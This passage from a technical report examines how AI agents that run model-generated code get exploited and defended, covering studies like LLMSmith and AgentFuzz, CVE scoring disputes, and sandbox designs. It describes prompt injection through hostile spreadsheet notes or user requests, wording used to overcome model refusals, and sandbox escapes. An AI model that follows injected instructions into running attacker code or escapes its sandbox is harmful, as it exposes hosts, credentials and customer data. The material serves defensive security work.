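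CVE-2026-26030 shows that a narrow tool is not necessarily safe. `search_hotels` had one argument and a modest purpose, and the list of tools that the model could call would have looked safe. The framework exposed the host through the way it handled the argument. The second flaw in Microsoft's post, in a file transfer function, also depended on an argument that the model could set. Microsoft advises developers to treat every tool parameter that the model can influence as "attacker-controlled input". A review of a fixed function therefore has to follow each argument to every place that uses it, including inside the framework.

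### Work that nobody can list in advance

The best argument for generated code is that some work has no procedure known in advance. An analyst who sees French sales fall might ask whether one large customer left, a price rose or a delivery was late, and each answer leads to the next question. A developer could write a function for any of these questions after hearing it, but could not have written functions for all of them beforehand.

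Beurer-Kellner and colleagues favour constrained designs but acknowledge this drawback. For an assistant that finds and organises files, a fixed set of commands shifts most of the work to whoever designs the commands and loses much of the model's ability to search by meaning. For the furniture chatbot, a fixed list of requests means refusing legitimate questions that the developers did not think of. They consider the action-selector pattern for only two of their ten case studies. For another of the ten, an agent that answers questions from company databases much like the sales assistant, they keep the Python interpreter but recommend isolating it.

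Fixed rules can also fail on messy documents. Trooskens and colleagues tested a set of written text patterns on 5,680 invoices from hundreds of vendors, many of them badly scanned. The patterns took less than a millisecond per invoice but found only 20.3% of key fields, such as the invoice number and total, while a model found 80.0%. The patterns did worst on customer names (10.1%) and amounts of money (9.2%). Reviewing them more carefully would not have fixed this, because the layouts varied too much to describe in advance.

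Somebody also has to write, test and document each narrow tool, and update it when the database changes. Adding arguments multiplies the number of valid calls. If `sales_report` also accepted one of 20 product categories and one of 12 months, it would have 600,000 valid calls instead of 2,500, and testing them all at the same speed would take more than eight hours. Developers would normally test each argument separately and a sample of the combinations, which gives less certainty.

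Under this pressure, developers are tempted to replace many narrow tools with one general tool. For example, a `run_report` function might take a list of columns, a grouping and a formula. If the function passes the formula to `eval`, it executes model-written code, as LLMMathChain did. Williams recommends a compromise in which disposable programs call specific tools. This keeps some of the flexibility, but the programs still need somewhere safe to run.

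### Having a model write the function once

Much of the effort that narrow tools require is in writing their code, which models now do well. A developer can ask a model for a function, review and test it, and ship it like any other code. When users later ask questions, the application runs the reviewed function, and the model only chooses its arguments.

*Building an internal agent*, a post by an engineer at Imprint, describes a model-driven workflow for a chat channel where programmers posted proposed code changes for review. The workflow read the last ten messages, checked whether each change had been merged, and marked the finished ones. It mostly worked, but it sometimes marked a change that was still waiting for review, and then nobody looked at it. The engineer replaced the workflow with a Python script that goes through code review and can call a model where one is useful. Imprint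 still starts every workflow with a model controlling it, then rewrites the ones that prove too slow or unreliable. A coding assistant can almost always turn the original prompt into a script on the first attempt.

Trooskens and colleagues, five of whom work for the company XY.AI Labs, tested a more formal version. A developer describes a workflow in a structured file, and a model writes a function of 20 to 50 lines that fits into a tested template. The function must then pass four stages:

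1. A security scan looks for known weaknesses, such as code that runs system commands.
2. A syntax check parses the code and checks its types.
3. A trial run executes it on test data in a sandbox.
4. An accuracy check compares its output with known correct answers.

If a stage fails, the model tries again with the error report. In a test of 400 tasks that required choosing and calling the right function, 384 of the resulting programs were correct. The accuracy check caught the other 16, which had all run without an error but returned a wrong value. Blind execution would have passed those wrong values to the user.

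Writing a function once can also be cheaper. If generation takes *G* tokens, a model-driven request takes *R*, and a request to the finished program takes *r*, the method pays for itself after

*G* / (*R* − *r*)

requests. In the test, *G* was 9,600, *R* was 552 and *r* was zero, so the break-even point came at about 17 requests. After 1,000 requests, the finished program had used 57 times fewer tokens. These savings assume that the same structured task recurs and never needs a model again, which would not be true of the sales assistant, because a model still has to turn each question into arguments. If that took 500 tokens, and writing a new program each time took 2,000, the break-even point would be 9,600 / 1,500, or between six and seven questions.

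The security results show the risk of leaving the review to software. The code scan raised no false alarms on 20 harmless samples, but it missed 5 of 20 vulnerable ones. The generated functions were also harder for a person to check. Their cyclomatic complexity, which measures the number of separate paths through the code, averaged 23.8, compared with 8 for code written by people. A reviewer would be wise to ask for a simpler version of any function that is hard to follow.

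That review matters because models can write the same flaw the method is supposed to avoid. In *BaxBench* (2025), a test of whether models write correct and secure server software, the open model Qwen2.5 72B wrote a calculator website without being given any special instructions about security. The site passed whatever a visitor typed directly to `eval`, so any visitor could have run commands on it, even though no model was involved once it was running. The program was only 26 lines long, and a competent reviewer would have seen the problem within a minute.

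Hostile text can also reach the model while it is writing the function. If a developer supplies a distributor's real spreadsheet as a sample, it may include the hostile note in the comments column, which could then influence code that the company ships to everyone. Invented rows with the same column names would work just as well.

Some systems have the model write a plan instead of a program. *Agentic Compilation* (2026) describes web automation in which a model writes a workflow once as structured JSON, and a purpose-built engine executes it on every later run. The engine performs only the kinds of steps its developers built. A reviewer still has to check what each step does with its arguments, as with any fixed tool.

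### Dividing the tasks

A task belongs in ordinary code if someone can state the procedure before seeing the request. This covers arithmetic, currency conversion, filtering, rankings and standard monthly reports. It also covers the rules for who may see which figures, since an attacker would gain most from changing those.

Many business tasks have fixed steps but need judgement within one of them. Trooskens and colleagues handle these with a fixed program that calls a model for that step alone and accepts the answer only in a set format. On the invoices, this design matched the model's 80.0% on key fields and scored 80.4% against 74.5% on individual lines. In their medical example, the program decides whether an insurer will pay for a diabetes drug. A model extracts a few facts from the patient's notes, such as the diagnosis and body mass index, and ordinary code applies the coverage rules.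 If the blood-sugar reading is implausible, the case goes to a person. A hostile note in the file could still make the model extract a false but plausible body mass index and lead to an approval, but it couldn't add a command to the program.

Moving the fixed steps into code need not make an agent less capable. Qi and colleagues tested an agent on OSWorld, a set of tasks carried out through a computer's graphical interface. Their program controlled the loop and called Claude Sonnet 4.6 for individual decisions. This agent completed 86.8% of the tasks in at most 15 steps, while the same model scored 72.1% on the public leaderboard with up to 100 steps. The two agents differed in other ways, so the loop may not account for the whole improvement.

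Generated code is justified when the steps depend on what the agent finds, such as when it explores an unfamiliar spreadsheet or tests explanations for a fall in sales. Qi and colleagues concede that an agent whose model decides what to do next may suit such work, and Trooskens and colleagues make the same distinction.

A sales assistant could use all three arrangements. `sales_report` and `top_countries` would answer the routine questions. A fixed program would import distributors' spreadsheets and use a model only to match their column names to the company's. Unusual questions would go to a code agent in an isolated environment, with a copy of the orders and no passwords. The application could log those questions. If the same kind kept recurring, a developer could have a model write a function for it and, after reviewing the code, add it to the fixed set.

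## How many applications are affected, and what counts as a vulnerability

Nobody knows what share of agent applications would let an outsider run commands through generated code. Researchers' measurements since 2023 range from under 2% to 70% of projects, mainly because each team chose its sample differently. The count also depends on the definition of a vulnerability, which is harder than usual to agree on when running code is the advertised feature.

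### Attacks on public applications

Liu and colleagues built their hash and decoding tests for real code execution into a larger tool called LLMSmith. LLMSmith searches a framework's source code backwards from a sink such as `exec`. It finds the functions that call the sink, then the functions that call those, until it reaches one that an application developer would use. A person then checks whether a user's text can reach the sink by that route. One route in LangChain ran from a function that creates an agent for reading spreadsheets, through code in two other files, to `exec`.

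In 2023 Liu and colleagues reported 13 vulnerabilities in 6 frameworks. In the final version of their paper, from October 2024, they reported 20 in 11 frameworks, of which 19 allowed remote code execution and one allowed reading and writing files. The later count covers five more frameworks, so the increase doesn't show that the problem was growing. Three of the 20 needed no prompt. An attacker could exploit two of these through a hostile file that the application loads, and the third by sending code directly to a web address.

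The team then attacked 51 publicly accessible applications. They succeeded against 17, and 16 of those allowed remote code execution. In 14 cases they could take lasting control of the server.

Liu and colleagues' attacks worked on 17 of the 51 applications they tested, but this does not show that a third of all such applications were vulnerable, because they looked for applications where they expected to find the flaw. They searched GitHub for projects that called any of six functions they already knew to be dangerous, found 453, and kept the 24 that had a working public website. They then used keywords from those projects' descriptions to search app directories for similar products, and kept 27 whose source code they did not have. The attacks worked on 14 of the first group and only 3 of the second. Reading the source code helps an attacker, but every application in the first group was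 also already known to call a dangerous function.

The success rate also depends on how the failures are counted. Of the 34 applications that resisted, 13 were broken and ten seemed unable to run code at all. Excluding the broken ones raises the success rate from 33% to 45%. Of the 20 applications that passed the test for running code, 16 (80%) allowed remote code execution. This last figure is the most relevant to blind execution, but it comes from 20 applications built on early frameworks, such as LangChain 0.0.232, and is now dated.

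### Automated attacks on popular agents

In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 20 well-known agents with a tool called AgentFuzz. Fuzzing means running a program repeatedly on automatically varied inputs until one exposes a fault. AgentFuzz writes an ordinary request that should lead the agent to use a tool containing a sink. It tracks how close the program gets to the sink, rewrites the request and tries again. Once the program reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless command to confirm that an attacker could control what runs.

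AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of the 20 agents, and the team confirmed by hand that all 34 were exploitable. Exploiting 14 of them required extra wording to overcome the model's instructions or refusals, and five required a sandbox escape, so at least 15 required neither. Every agent ran on GPT-4o, which is now old. A newer model would probably refuse more often, but the applications would still contain the same sinks.

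Liu, Zhang and colleagues searched GitHub for terms such as "AI Agent", sorted the results by popularity, and kept applications with more than 1,000 stars and a web service, because servers are more serious targets. The sample therefore leaves out obscure projects, desktop tools and private company software. It also has only 20 applications, so even if they had been chosen at random, the true share of affected applications could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The 34 flaws include database injection and forged network requests as well as code execution.

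The flaws AgentFuzz missed add more uncertainty. It examined 828 places where the agents call a sink. The team reviewed 83 of those it had passed as safe and found one that was unsafe. If that proportion held for the rest, AgentFuzz missed about ten flaws, though a single case is a poor basis for an estimate. When the team ran LLMSmith on the same 20 agents, it found only 10 of the flaws and raised 332 false alarms. LLMSmith missed most of the others because its list of sinks had only three functions.

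### Scanning thousands of projects

In *TaintP2X*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed source code without running it, because running an application takes work. Their tool marks all model output as untrusted and traces it through the program to any of 236 sensitive functions. A language model then helps discard false alarms, such as routes where the prompt is fixed, so no user can influence it.

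Across 4,772 GitHub repositories, the tool reported 101 routes in 75 projects, and 74 of the routes led to code or command injection. Here the share of affected projects is tiny:

| Study | Projects examined | Projects affected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith, source code available | 24 | 14 | 58.3% |
| LLMSmith, no source code | 27 | 3 | 11.1% |
| AgentFuzz | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| TaintP2X | 4,772 | 75 | 1.6% |

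The 1.6% could be too high or too low. The tool found 27 of the 35 known flaws in a test set, so it probably missed some in the repositories too. But developers had confirmed only seven of the reported vulnerabilities and fixed five. The unconfirmed reports may be real flaws, false alarms or flaws in unmaintained projects. A large collection of repositories also includes many that have no reason to run generated code, which makes the share lower than it would be among code agents alone.

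A reliable estimate of the share of vulnerable applications would need a random sample of applications in use, including private ones like the sales assistant, and permission to attack them. Both are hard to get. Estimates are also difficult in a related field, the security of AI-assisted programming. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviews 142 studies in that field and finds that they differ in their terms, assumptions about attackers and evaluation methods.

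### Counting known vulnerabilities

Two other studies start from published vulnerabilities instead of applications. Shen, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, analysed 221 vulnerabilities from 50 software components, dated from 2023 to 2025, and sorted them into 14 types with 15 root causes. Such a collection can show which mistakes recur but not how common they are, because it excludes applications without a known vulnerability.

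Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, asked how many "AI vulnerabilities" involve a model. They collected the 2,888 published vulnerabilities they could match to the 230 open-source components on huntr's list of bounty targets. Five researchers labelled each record independently. Only 116 were related to language models, and these make up the LiLCVE dataset. In 75 of them, the flaw was in software built around a model, but an attacker did not need the model to exploit it, as when a program unpacks a malicious model file. The other 41 could be exploited only if a model was involved.

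Twenty of those 41 flaws involved a sink that ran code or an expression written by a model. The paper's examples include LLMMathChain, the calculator that ran Python. Blind execution therefore accounts for about half of the flaws that need a model and under 1% of the 2,888 records. Neither figure measures the share of applications affected, because components are listed only if huntr pays for reports about them, and a component that attracts many bug hunters will have more known flaws than one that nobody examines.

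### Can models repair the flaws?

Ma and colleagues also asked AI agents to repair the vulnerabilities in LiLCVE. They combined five repair agents with four models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2-Codex. A repair counted only if the software still built, every version of the attack failed, and the legitimate functions still worked. To keep the tests repeatable, the team replayed fixed attack code instead of prompting a model to write it each time.

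On average, the agents repaired 25.8% of the 41 flaws that need a model, about 11 percentage points less than for the other 75. GPT-4o repaired 7.3% in two of its five setups. The best combination, GPT-5.2-Codex with the agent OpenHands, repaired 53.7%, and newer models would probably do better. That combination repaired 15 of the 20 flaws involving generated code, which were among the easier ones to repair, probably because a call to `exec` is easy to find.

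The model's role may not explain all of the difference between the two groups. Before adjustment, the odds of a successful repair were 0.58 times those for the other 75 flaws. The ratio rose to 0.78 after the team adjusted for all the other factors, including programming language, severity and year. The correct repairs were also longer, with a median of 43 changed lines against 14.

The most common failure was a patch that kept the software working but left part of the attack open. In one case, a model wrote database queries for the framework LlamaIndex, and an attacker could create files with SQLite's ATTACH command. The repair agent's patch searched each query for dangerous words, which also blocked harmless queries containing the word "attach". The human developers instead made the database block the operation, however the query was worded.

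### Feature or flaw

If a reseller gets the sales assistant to print the database password, the company could blame smolagents for running the program. Hugging Face could reply that a code agent is meant to run code, and that the company chose to let strangers use it.

JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* calls a prompt injection "isolated" when the model's output is only shown on screen, and "integrated" when the application connects that output to commands or decisions. This connection makes an injection severe. But the framework supplies the connection and the application developer turns it on, so the distinction doesn't settle whether responsibility lies with the framework or the developer.

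Maintainers tend to treat code execution as a documented feature and escapes from its restrictions as bugs. Hugging Face, for example, patched the early escapes from LocalPythonExecutor. When Liu and colleagues reported their findings, 8 of the 11 framework teams replied within about two days, although fixes often took much longer. LangChain and LlamaIndex also began to warn developers about their functions that run code. These warnings are useful, but they also shift responsibility from the framework to the developers who build on it.

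Application developers don't always take on that responsibility. Liu and colleagues found protection around code execution in only two of the 51 applications in the LLMSmith tests. Both ran the code in the visitor's browser instead of on the server. Liu, Zhang and colleagues noticed that agent developers often write their security rules into the prompt. Microsoft's agent framework TaskWeaver, for example, used its prompt to instruct the planning model to reject requests with security risks. Some application developers fixed a reported flaw within two hours, while others left seven reports unanswered.

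Bug bounty programmes have to decide case by case what counts as a vulnerability, because the decision determines who gets paid. huntr lists 23 reports about smolagents and paid for one, the escape that became CVE-2025-5120. It closed ten as "informative", five as not applicable, three as duplicates and three as spam, and one reporter withdrew. Judging by the titles, huntr seems to have turned down reports of documented behaviour, such as the Python tool running Python or a developer getting more capabilities by authorising more imports, and paid for a program that got past the restrictions. But it also closed a report of escapes from version 1.13.0 as informative, which doesn't fit that rule, and the list doesn't include reasons.

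huntr's highest reward for smolagents is only $500, which may affect what people submit. Several of the report titles read like complaints about the idea of a code agent.

A rejected report can still become an official vulnerability. In December 2025 the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a disclosure programme run by the security company Trend, reported a flaw in how smolagents unpacks data from its remote executor. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face smolagents Remote Python Executor Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025) gives the timeline:

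- **9 December.** ZDI submits the report to another organisation's bounty programme.
- **10 December.** The programme rejects it as out of scope.
- **11 December.** The vendor closes the case as a duplicate of another report.
- **12 December.** ZDI warns the vendor that it will publish.
- **18 December.** ZDI publishes the flaw as a "0-day" and advises people to restrict their use of the product.

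A duplicate implies an earlier report, and huntr's list does include two earlier reports of unsafe unpacking in smolagents, from June and July 2025, both closed as informative. GCVE's vulnerability database entry *CVE-2025-14931* (2025) shows that ZDI then issued the CVE itself. CIRCL's *Hugging Face smolagents* (2025) lists the CVE with the most severe setting for every part of the score.

ZDI's own staff found the flaw, and ZDI published it and issued its CVE. huntr likewise issued the CVE for the escape it had paid for. A CVE therefore means that an authorised issuer considered something a vulnerability, even if the maintainers disagreed. A missing CVE may mean only that no authorised issuer was interested.

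It is probably fairest to assign responsibility by what each component's users had reason to expect. Python's `exec` is meant to run any code it receives, so when an application passes it a stranger's text, the flaw is in the application. Developers have no reason to expect a calculator or a hotel search to run code, so those who used LLMMathChain or Semantic Kernel had little chance to take precautions, and the flaw is in the framework. If generated code runs in an isolated environment that holds nothing of value, running it is not a flaw in either the application or the framework.

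LocalPythonExecutor is the hard case because Hugging Face changed what it promised. When Hugging Face described the executor as more secure than ordinary Python, an escape broke that promise. Under the 2026 wording, Hugging Face could say that an escape breaks no promise. But the executor is still the default, which is also a kind of promise, so Hugging Face still bears some responsibility, as does any company that opens the default to the public.

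### Why the same flaw scores 7.6 and 9.9

Sources also disagree about severity. CVE Program's *Sandbox Escape Vulnerability in huggingface/smolagents* (2025), the official record of CVE-2025-5120, gives huntr's score of 7.6 (high). GitHub's advisory for the same flaw, reproduced in GCVE's *smolagents has Sandbox Escape Vulnerability in the local_python_executor.py Module* (2025), uses severity settings that produce a score of 9.9 (critical).

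A CVSS base score reflects how much harm an attack does and how easy it is to carry out. huntr and GitHub both assumed that an attacker can work over a network, with little difficulty and no account. They also both assumed a high impact on data integrity and a low impact on data confidentiality and service availability. But huntr assumed that a user must do something for the attack to work and that the harm stays within the vulnerable component, while GitHub assumed that no user action is needed and that the harm extends beyond that component.

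If the harm stays within the component, the score is the sum of two numbers, rounded up to one decimal place:

impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.78 × 0.44 × 0.78) ≈ 4.70

ease = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × *u*

The value of *u* is 0.62 if a user must act and 0.85 if nobody need do so. The ease is then 2.84 or 3.89, and the score is 7.6 or 8.6. The formula changes slightly if the harm can spread, which gives four possible scores:

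| | Harm stays in the component | Harm spreads beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| A user must act | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| No user need act | 8.6 | 9.9 |

Neither change is enough to make the flaw critical, which requires 9.0. Both together are.

Because smolagents is a library, whether a user must act depends on the application built with it, and the same flaw in the same version can deserve either user-interaction setting. If a hostile reseller types the request, nobody else has to do anything. If the attack is hidden in a distributor's spreadsheet, an employee has to upload it. If the assistant automatically reads a mailbox every night, an attacker only has to send an email.

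The argument about features and flaws also applies to whether the harm "spreads", because escaping from a sandbox counts as spreading only if the sandbox was a security boundary. GitHub's setting implies that LocalPythonExecutor is one, while huntr's implies that it is not, even though huntr describes the executor in the record as a "core security boundary".

Other databases repeat one of these ratings or add their own. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026) lists the flaw at 9.9, while another OSV entry lists it at 7.6 under its CVE number. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-30998 · Hugging Face · Smolagents* (2025) assumes a high impact of every kind and scores the flaw 10. That is defensible, since someone who can run any program on the host can usually read its files too. The settings in Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-5120 smolagents* are inconsistent. For CVSS 3.1, they assume that no user is involved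 and the harm spreads, but for the newer CVSS 4.0, they assume that a user is involved and no other system is affected.

This weakens any comparison that relies on severity labels. Ma and colleagues found that 51.2% of the flaws needing a model were critical, a larger share than in their other groups. The finding is plausible because many of those flaws let an attacker run code. But whether an analyst rates a flaw as critical can depend on whether they picture a public chatbot or an employee with a spreadsheet.

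### Evidence of real attacks

Most evidence that attackers can exploit generated code comes from researchers' own demonstrations. The LLMSmith and AgentFuzz teams both ran real attacks to find and report flaws. In an assessment dated 28 July 2025, included in the official record for CVE-2025-5120, the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated exploitation as "poc", meaning that a proof of concept existed but CISA knew of no active attacks. Securitricks' *CVE-2025-5120*, an aggregator's page, indicates that the flaw is not in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used.

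Fluid Attacks also gives the flaw's EPSS score, a statistical estimate of the chance that someone will exploit a vulnerability within 30 days. The score was 0.00088, or roughly one in 1,100. About three-quarters of scored vulnerabilities have a higher score.

There is no documented criminal use of this particular flaw, and the public case that this class of flaws is dangerous rests more on what attackers could do than on what they have done. That should lower a company's estimate of the immediate danger only a little, because a company that noticed a stolen customer list might never trace it to the assistant.

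Attacks on open code endpoints are a separate problem, though people can easily mistake them for evidence about code agents. An endpoint is a web address to which other programs send requests. Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, had one that checked code for its users, and Liu and colleagues found that an attacker could send it code that it would run. If such an endpoint requires no login, anyone who can reach it can take over the server. No model reads a prompt or writes a program in these attacks, so a better-trained model would make no difference. A login requirement would keep strangers out of the endpoint, but it would not keep the distributor's spreadsheet out of the sales assistant. An attack on such an endpoint shows that criminals target AI software, but it doesn't show how often prompt injection leads to remote code execution.

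## Running generated code in isolation

An isolated environment keeps a harmful program away from the host's files, passwords and network connections, although the program still runs. If the sales assistant runs its generated code in a container or a virtual machine, a program that deletes every file it can find deletes only the files inside that environment. The application can then discard the environment and start a new one.

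Suppose the company runs generated code in a container and keeps the database password and the key for the model service on the host. When an employee asks for the top five countries, the host runs `load_orders`, copies the rows into the container and sends in the generated program, which returns five names and totals. `load_orders` has to run on the host because it needs the database password, and any generated program could read the password if it were in the container.

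The dishonest reseller can still get the model to write a program that prints the application's settings, but the container holds no sensitive settings. The note in the distributor's spreadsheet can still lead the model to write a program that looks for the customer list, but the list is on the host, outside the container. Even if the program found the list, it could not send it over the network from a container with no outgoing access.

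An operating-system boundary is stronger than a restricted interpreter because generated code can't reach it by following links between Python objects. To open a file or send data, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel applies the same rules whatever Python code led to the request, and it also applies them to any programs the first one starts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends operating-system controls because an application that approves a command cannot see or control what that command then starts.

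Developers also have to decide how much of the agent to isolate. According to *Tide* (2026), hosted agent platforms give each agent its own small virtual machine, which contains both the generated code and the harness, the software that calls the model and carries out its tool calls. The remote executors in smolagents isolate only the generated code. Isolating both means less has to cross the boundary, but the harness needs a credential for the model service, which generated code might find. Isolating only the code keeps the credential outside the boundary, but variables, files and results must constantly cross it, and several published vulnerabilities arose from these transfers.

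### Containers, gVisor, microVMs and WebAssembly

The four common types of isolation differ mainly in what handles the generated code's requests.

In a container, the host's kernel gives a group of ordinary processes a private view of files, processes and network connections. The generated code uses the same kernel that isolates it, so a flaw in that kernel may let the code escape. Docker reduces this risk by blocking some system calls. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) confirmed that Docker's default settings still block 44 of more than 300 system calls.

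gVisor puts a second kernel between the generated code and the host. This kernel, called the Sentry, is an ordinary program that answers most system calls itself. A filter limits the Sentry to 84 kinds of system call to the real kernel. The drawback is that the Sentry imitates Linux imperfectly and adds work to each call, so some software runs slowly or not at all.

A microVM is a virtual machine stripped down to start quickly. It has its own kernel, and a small program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, connects it to a disk and a network. *SideKernel* (2026) explains that a hostile program would have to break out of this monitor to reach the host. The best-known monitor is Firecracker, which Amazon uses for its Lambda service and E2B uses for agents. Firecracker's filter permits 55 kinds of system call. MicroVMs need hardware support for virtualisation, which some rented servers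 don't offer.

WebAssembly can isolate code without a separate operating system. A program called a runtime translates the WebAssembly code for the processor and confines it to its own block of memory. The code cannot open files or connections by itself, and can call only the functions that the host supplies. *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (Fiasco, Besozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a runtime that developers can embed in an existing application. Embedding is convenient, but a flaw in the runtime would expose the host process. Running an agent's Python code also requires WebAssembly-compatible versions of Python and of every library the code uses.

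| Type | What enforces the boundary | Shared with the host | Start-up time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Host kernel | Kernel | About 300 ms | Building and updating images |
| gVisor | The Sentry, backed by a system-call filter | Kernel, through a narrow set of calls | About 200 ms | Slower system calls, some incompatible software |
| MicroVM | Virtual machine monitor and processor | Hardware and the monitor | About 100 ms, or 30 ms if prepared | Needs virtualisation support and its own kernel |
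| WebAssembly | Runtime | Often the host process | 6 to 188 ms | Limited choice of libraries |

The times for containers, gVisor and a fresh microVM come from *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), and the others come from Fiasco and colleagues. Wang and Zheng were promoting their own faster alternative, but their figure for Firecracker is close to the 94 to 96 ms that Fiasco and colleagues measured independently.

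WebAssembly's startup times vary widely partly because programs differ in size. Fiasco and colleagues started three small functions a thousand times each. In WebAssembly, a function that returned its input was ready in 5.6 ms on average, one that drew a fractal in 16.9 ms, and one that processed images in 188.0 ms, because the runtime had to compile a larger library first. Firecracker took about the same time to start all three, and it ran the image function in 101 ms, compared with 149 ms for WebAssembly. Neither set of figures transfers directly to an agent, because the microVMs in the test held tiny systems built for a single function, and a full Python interpreter is much larger than any of the three functions. However, a host can compile the interpreter once and reuse the result.

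### What makes a sandbox slow to start

How long a code agent waits usually depends more on the libraries it needs than on the type of isolation. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed a container that needed pandas and two large libraries for machine learning and language processing, on a machine that had not yet downloaded the container's image (the files it starts from). The container was ready after 17.4 seconds, of which downloading and unpacking the libraries took 15.0 and starting the container and importing them took 2.1. Replacing the container with a microVM might have saved a fifth of a second.

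Installing the libraries beforehand avoids the download, but importing them still takes time. In the same study, importing one library from disk took between 2.7 and 7.3 seconds, or 1.0 to 2.8 seconds if Python had already compiled it. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of the container's memory with the library loaded, took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds. Knowing what to load is difficult because in 30.8% of 6,833 agent sessions, the agent imported new packages after its first program. Readie therefore keeps a set of snapshots with different combinations of packages, picks the one with the lowest expected start-up time, and destroys the container after the program finishes.

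A company can avoid most of this delay. The sales assistant mostly needs pandas, so one image with pandas already installed would cover nearly every question. The agent can also start the environment once and keep it for the whole conversation. Hugging Face notes that Blaxel's virtual machines wake from hibernation in under 25 ms. NVIDIA points out that virtualisation overhead is often small compared with the time spent waiting for the model, so speed is a weak reason to run generated code on the host.

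### How strong each type is

Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested five isolation products on one Linux machine with their default settings. In one set of 28 checks, they looked for details of the host that a program running inside each product could read, such as the processor model or the disks' serial numbers. Two of the three microVM products revealed nothing, and the third revealed one detail. gVisor revealed two, and Daytona, which uses containers, revealed ten. An attacker can use a detail such as the kernel version to choose which known flaws to try, although none of the details are passwords.

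However, Daytona is a poor stand-in for an ordinary Docker container because it started its containers in privileged mode, which switches off Docker's default system-call filter and several other protections. A developer who copies this setting gets much weaker isolation than Docker provides by default.

The study supports preferring microVMs or gVisor to containers when strangers can influence the code. NVIDIA recommends the same, ranking full virtualisation above gVisor. But the evidence mostly concerns how these systems are designed. Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark, so nobody knows how many real attacks would get past a well-configured container but not a microVM. An ordinary container is still far safer than running the code with `exec`.

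### The controls NVIDIA asks for

An isolated environment protects only what the developer keeps outside it. NVIDIA's red team considers three controls mandatory for coding agents and recommends several more. The mandatory controls limit outgoing connections, file writes outside the agent's working folder, and changes to configuration files. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* draws on six months of tests, mostly on agents connected to chat systems, and adds advice on handling secrets and separating users.

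NVIDIA advises blocking all outgoing network connections (egress) except those to a short list of approved destinations. A program can use an open connection to send data out or to give an attacker a live command line inside the environment. Where a policy strictly limited these connections, NVIDIA's testers had to work through the agent's chat window, which was slower and less reliable. The policy should also cover DNS, the system that turns domain names into network addresses, because a program can hide data in the names it looks up.

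Code run with the Docker executor in smolagents can normally still reach the internet, and smolagents may need that connection to install packages. The executor also communicates with the container through a network port, so a developer can't just disconnect the container from the network. It is better to install the packages when building the image, then block the container's outgoing connections and leave the port open to the host.

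**File writes.** Generated code should be able to write only in its own working folder. If it can write elsewhere, it could overwrite a file that the host later runs, as in the `tools.py` example. Configuration files should be read-only to the generated code even inside that folder, because an agent's settings may name commands that the harness runs outside the sandbox. If a container shares a folder with the host, the host should not execute files from it. For the sales assistant, the simplest solution is to share no folder and copy the rows for each question into the container.

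**Secrets.** Developers often pass passwords to a container as environment variables, which are named settings that every program in the container can read. This is reasonable when the container runs only the company's own code, but a code agent may write a program that prints the passwords. NVIDIA's testers also found credentials in command histories and project files. NVIDIA recommends keeping secrets in a separate manager and, when a task needs access, issuing a token that permits only that task and expires soon afterwards.

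**Separating users.** NVIDIA found agents that held individual users' credentials but accepted requests from anyone on the internal network. It advises restricting each agent to authorised users and matching its permissions to those of the person asking. NVIDIA doesn't list a separate environment for each user among its mandatory controls, but the advice is hard to follow without one. If two resellers share a container, a program written for one may read files and variables left over from the other. Sivaraman and colleagues likewise warn that sharing live memory between requests can weaken isolation. Regularly destroying or rebuilding environments, which NVIDIA also recommends, removes the data, credentials and half-finished programs that tend to accumulate in them.

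### A fallback to a weaker executor

CrewAI had a Code Interpreter tool that was meant to run generated Python in a Docker container. If the tool couldn't reach Docker, it ran the program in SandboxPython, a restricted interpreter. CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) describes two flaws in this setup. In CVE-2026-2275, SandboxPython's blocklist omitted a module that can call compiled C functions. In CVE-2026-2287, CrewAI fell back to SandboxPython because it did not properly check that Docker was still running.

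CrewAI replied that the tool checked for Docker before running each program and that its documentation described the fallback. Both points may be true, but neither would alert a company if Docker crashed months after it had tested the assistant and seen every program run in a container. The assistant would keep answering questions, running programs with almost no isolation. CrewAI acknowledged that users might expect Docker's protection throughout and that the change was silent.

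In outline, the unsafe pattern looks like this:

```python
try:
    return container.run(program)
except ContainerUnavailable:
    return restricted_interpreter.run(program)
```

The safe version refuses to run the program:

```python
try:
    return container.run(program)
except ContainerUnavailable:
    raise ServiceUnavailable("Generated code cannot run at the moment")
```

Security engineers call the safe behaviour failing closed. The drawback is that employees get an error message until somebody restarts Docker, but the message alerts someone to a problem that the fallback hides. `sales_report` and `top_countries` would keep working, since they don't need the container.

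CrewAI first planned to add the missing module to the blocklist and to consider an option to fail closed. Blocking the module would have closed one attack path but left the other weaknesses common to such interpreters. By May 2026, CrewAI had instead removed the Code Interpreter tool, along with the Docker sandbox and SandboxPython. It deprecated `allow_code_execution` and now tells developers to use an external sandbox such as E2B.

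Wang and Zheng's process sandbox, Sandlock, applies the same principle at start-up. It depends on access controls that only recent versions of the Linux kernel have. If the kernel is too old, Sandlock does not run at all, rather than enforcing a weaker policy. Developers can test their own applications for the same behavior by stopping the sandbox service on a test machine, asking the agent a question that requires running code, and checking that the only result is an error.

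### Results that can run as code

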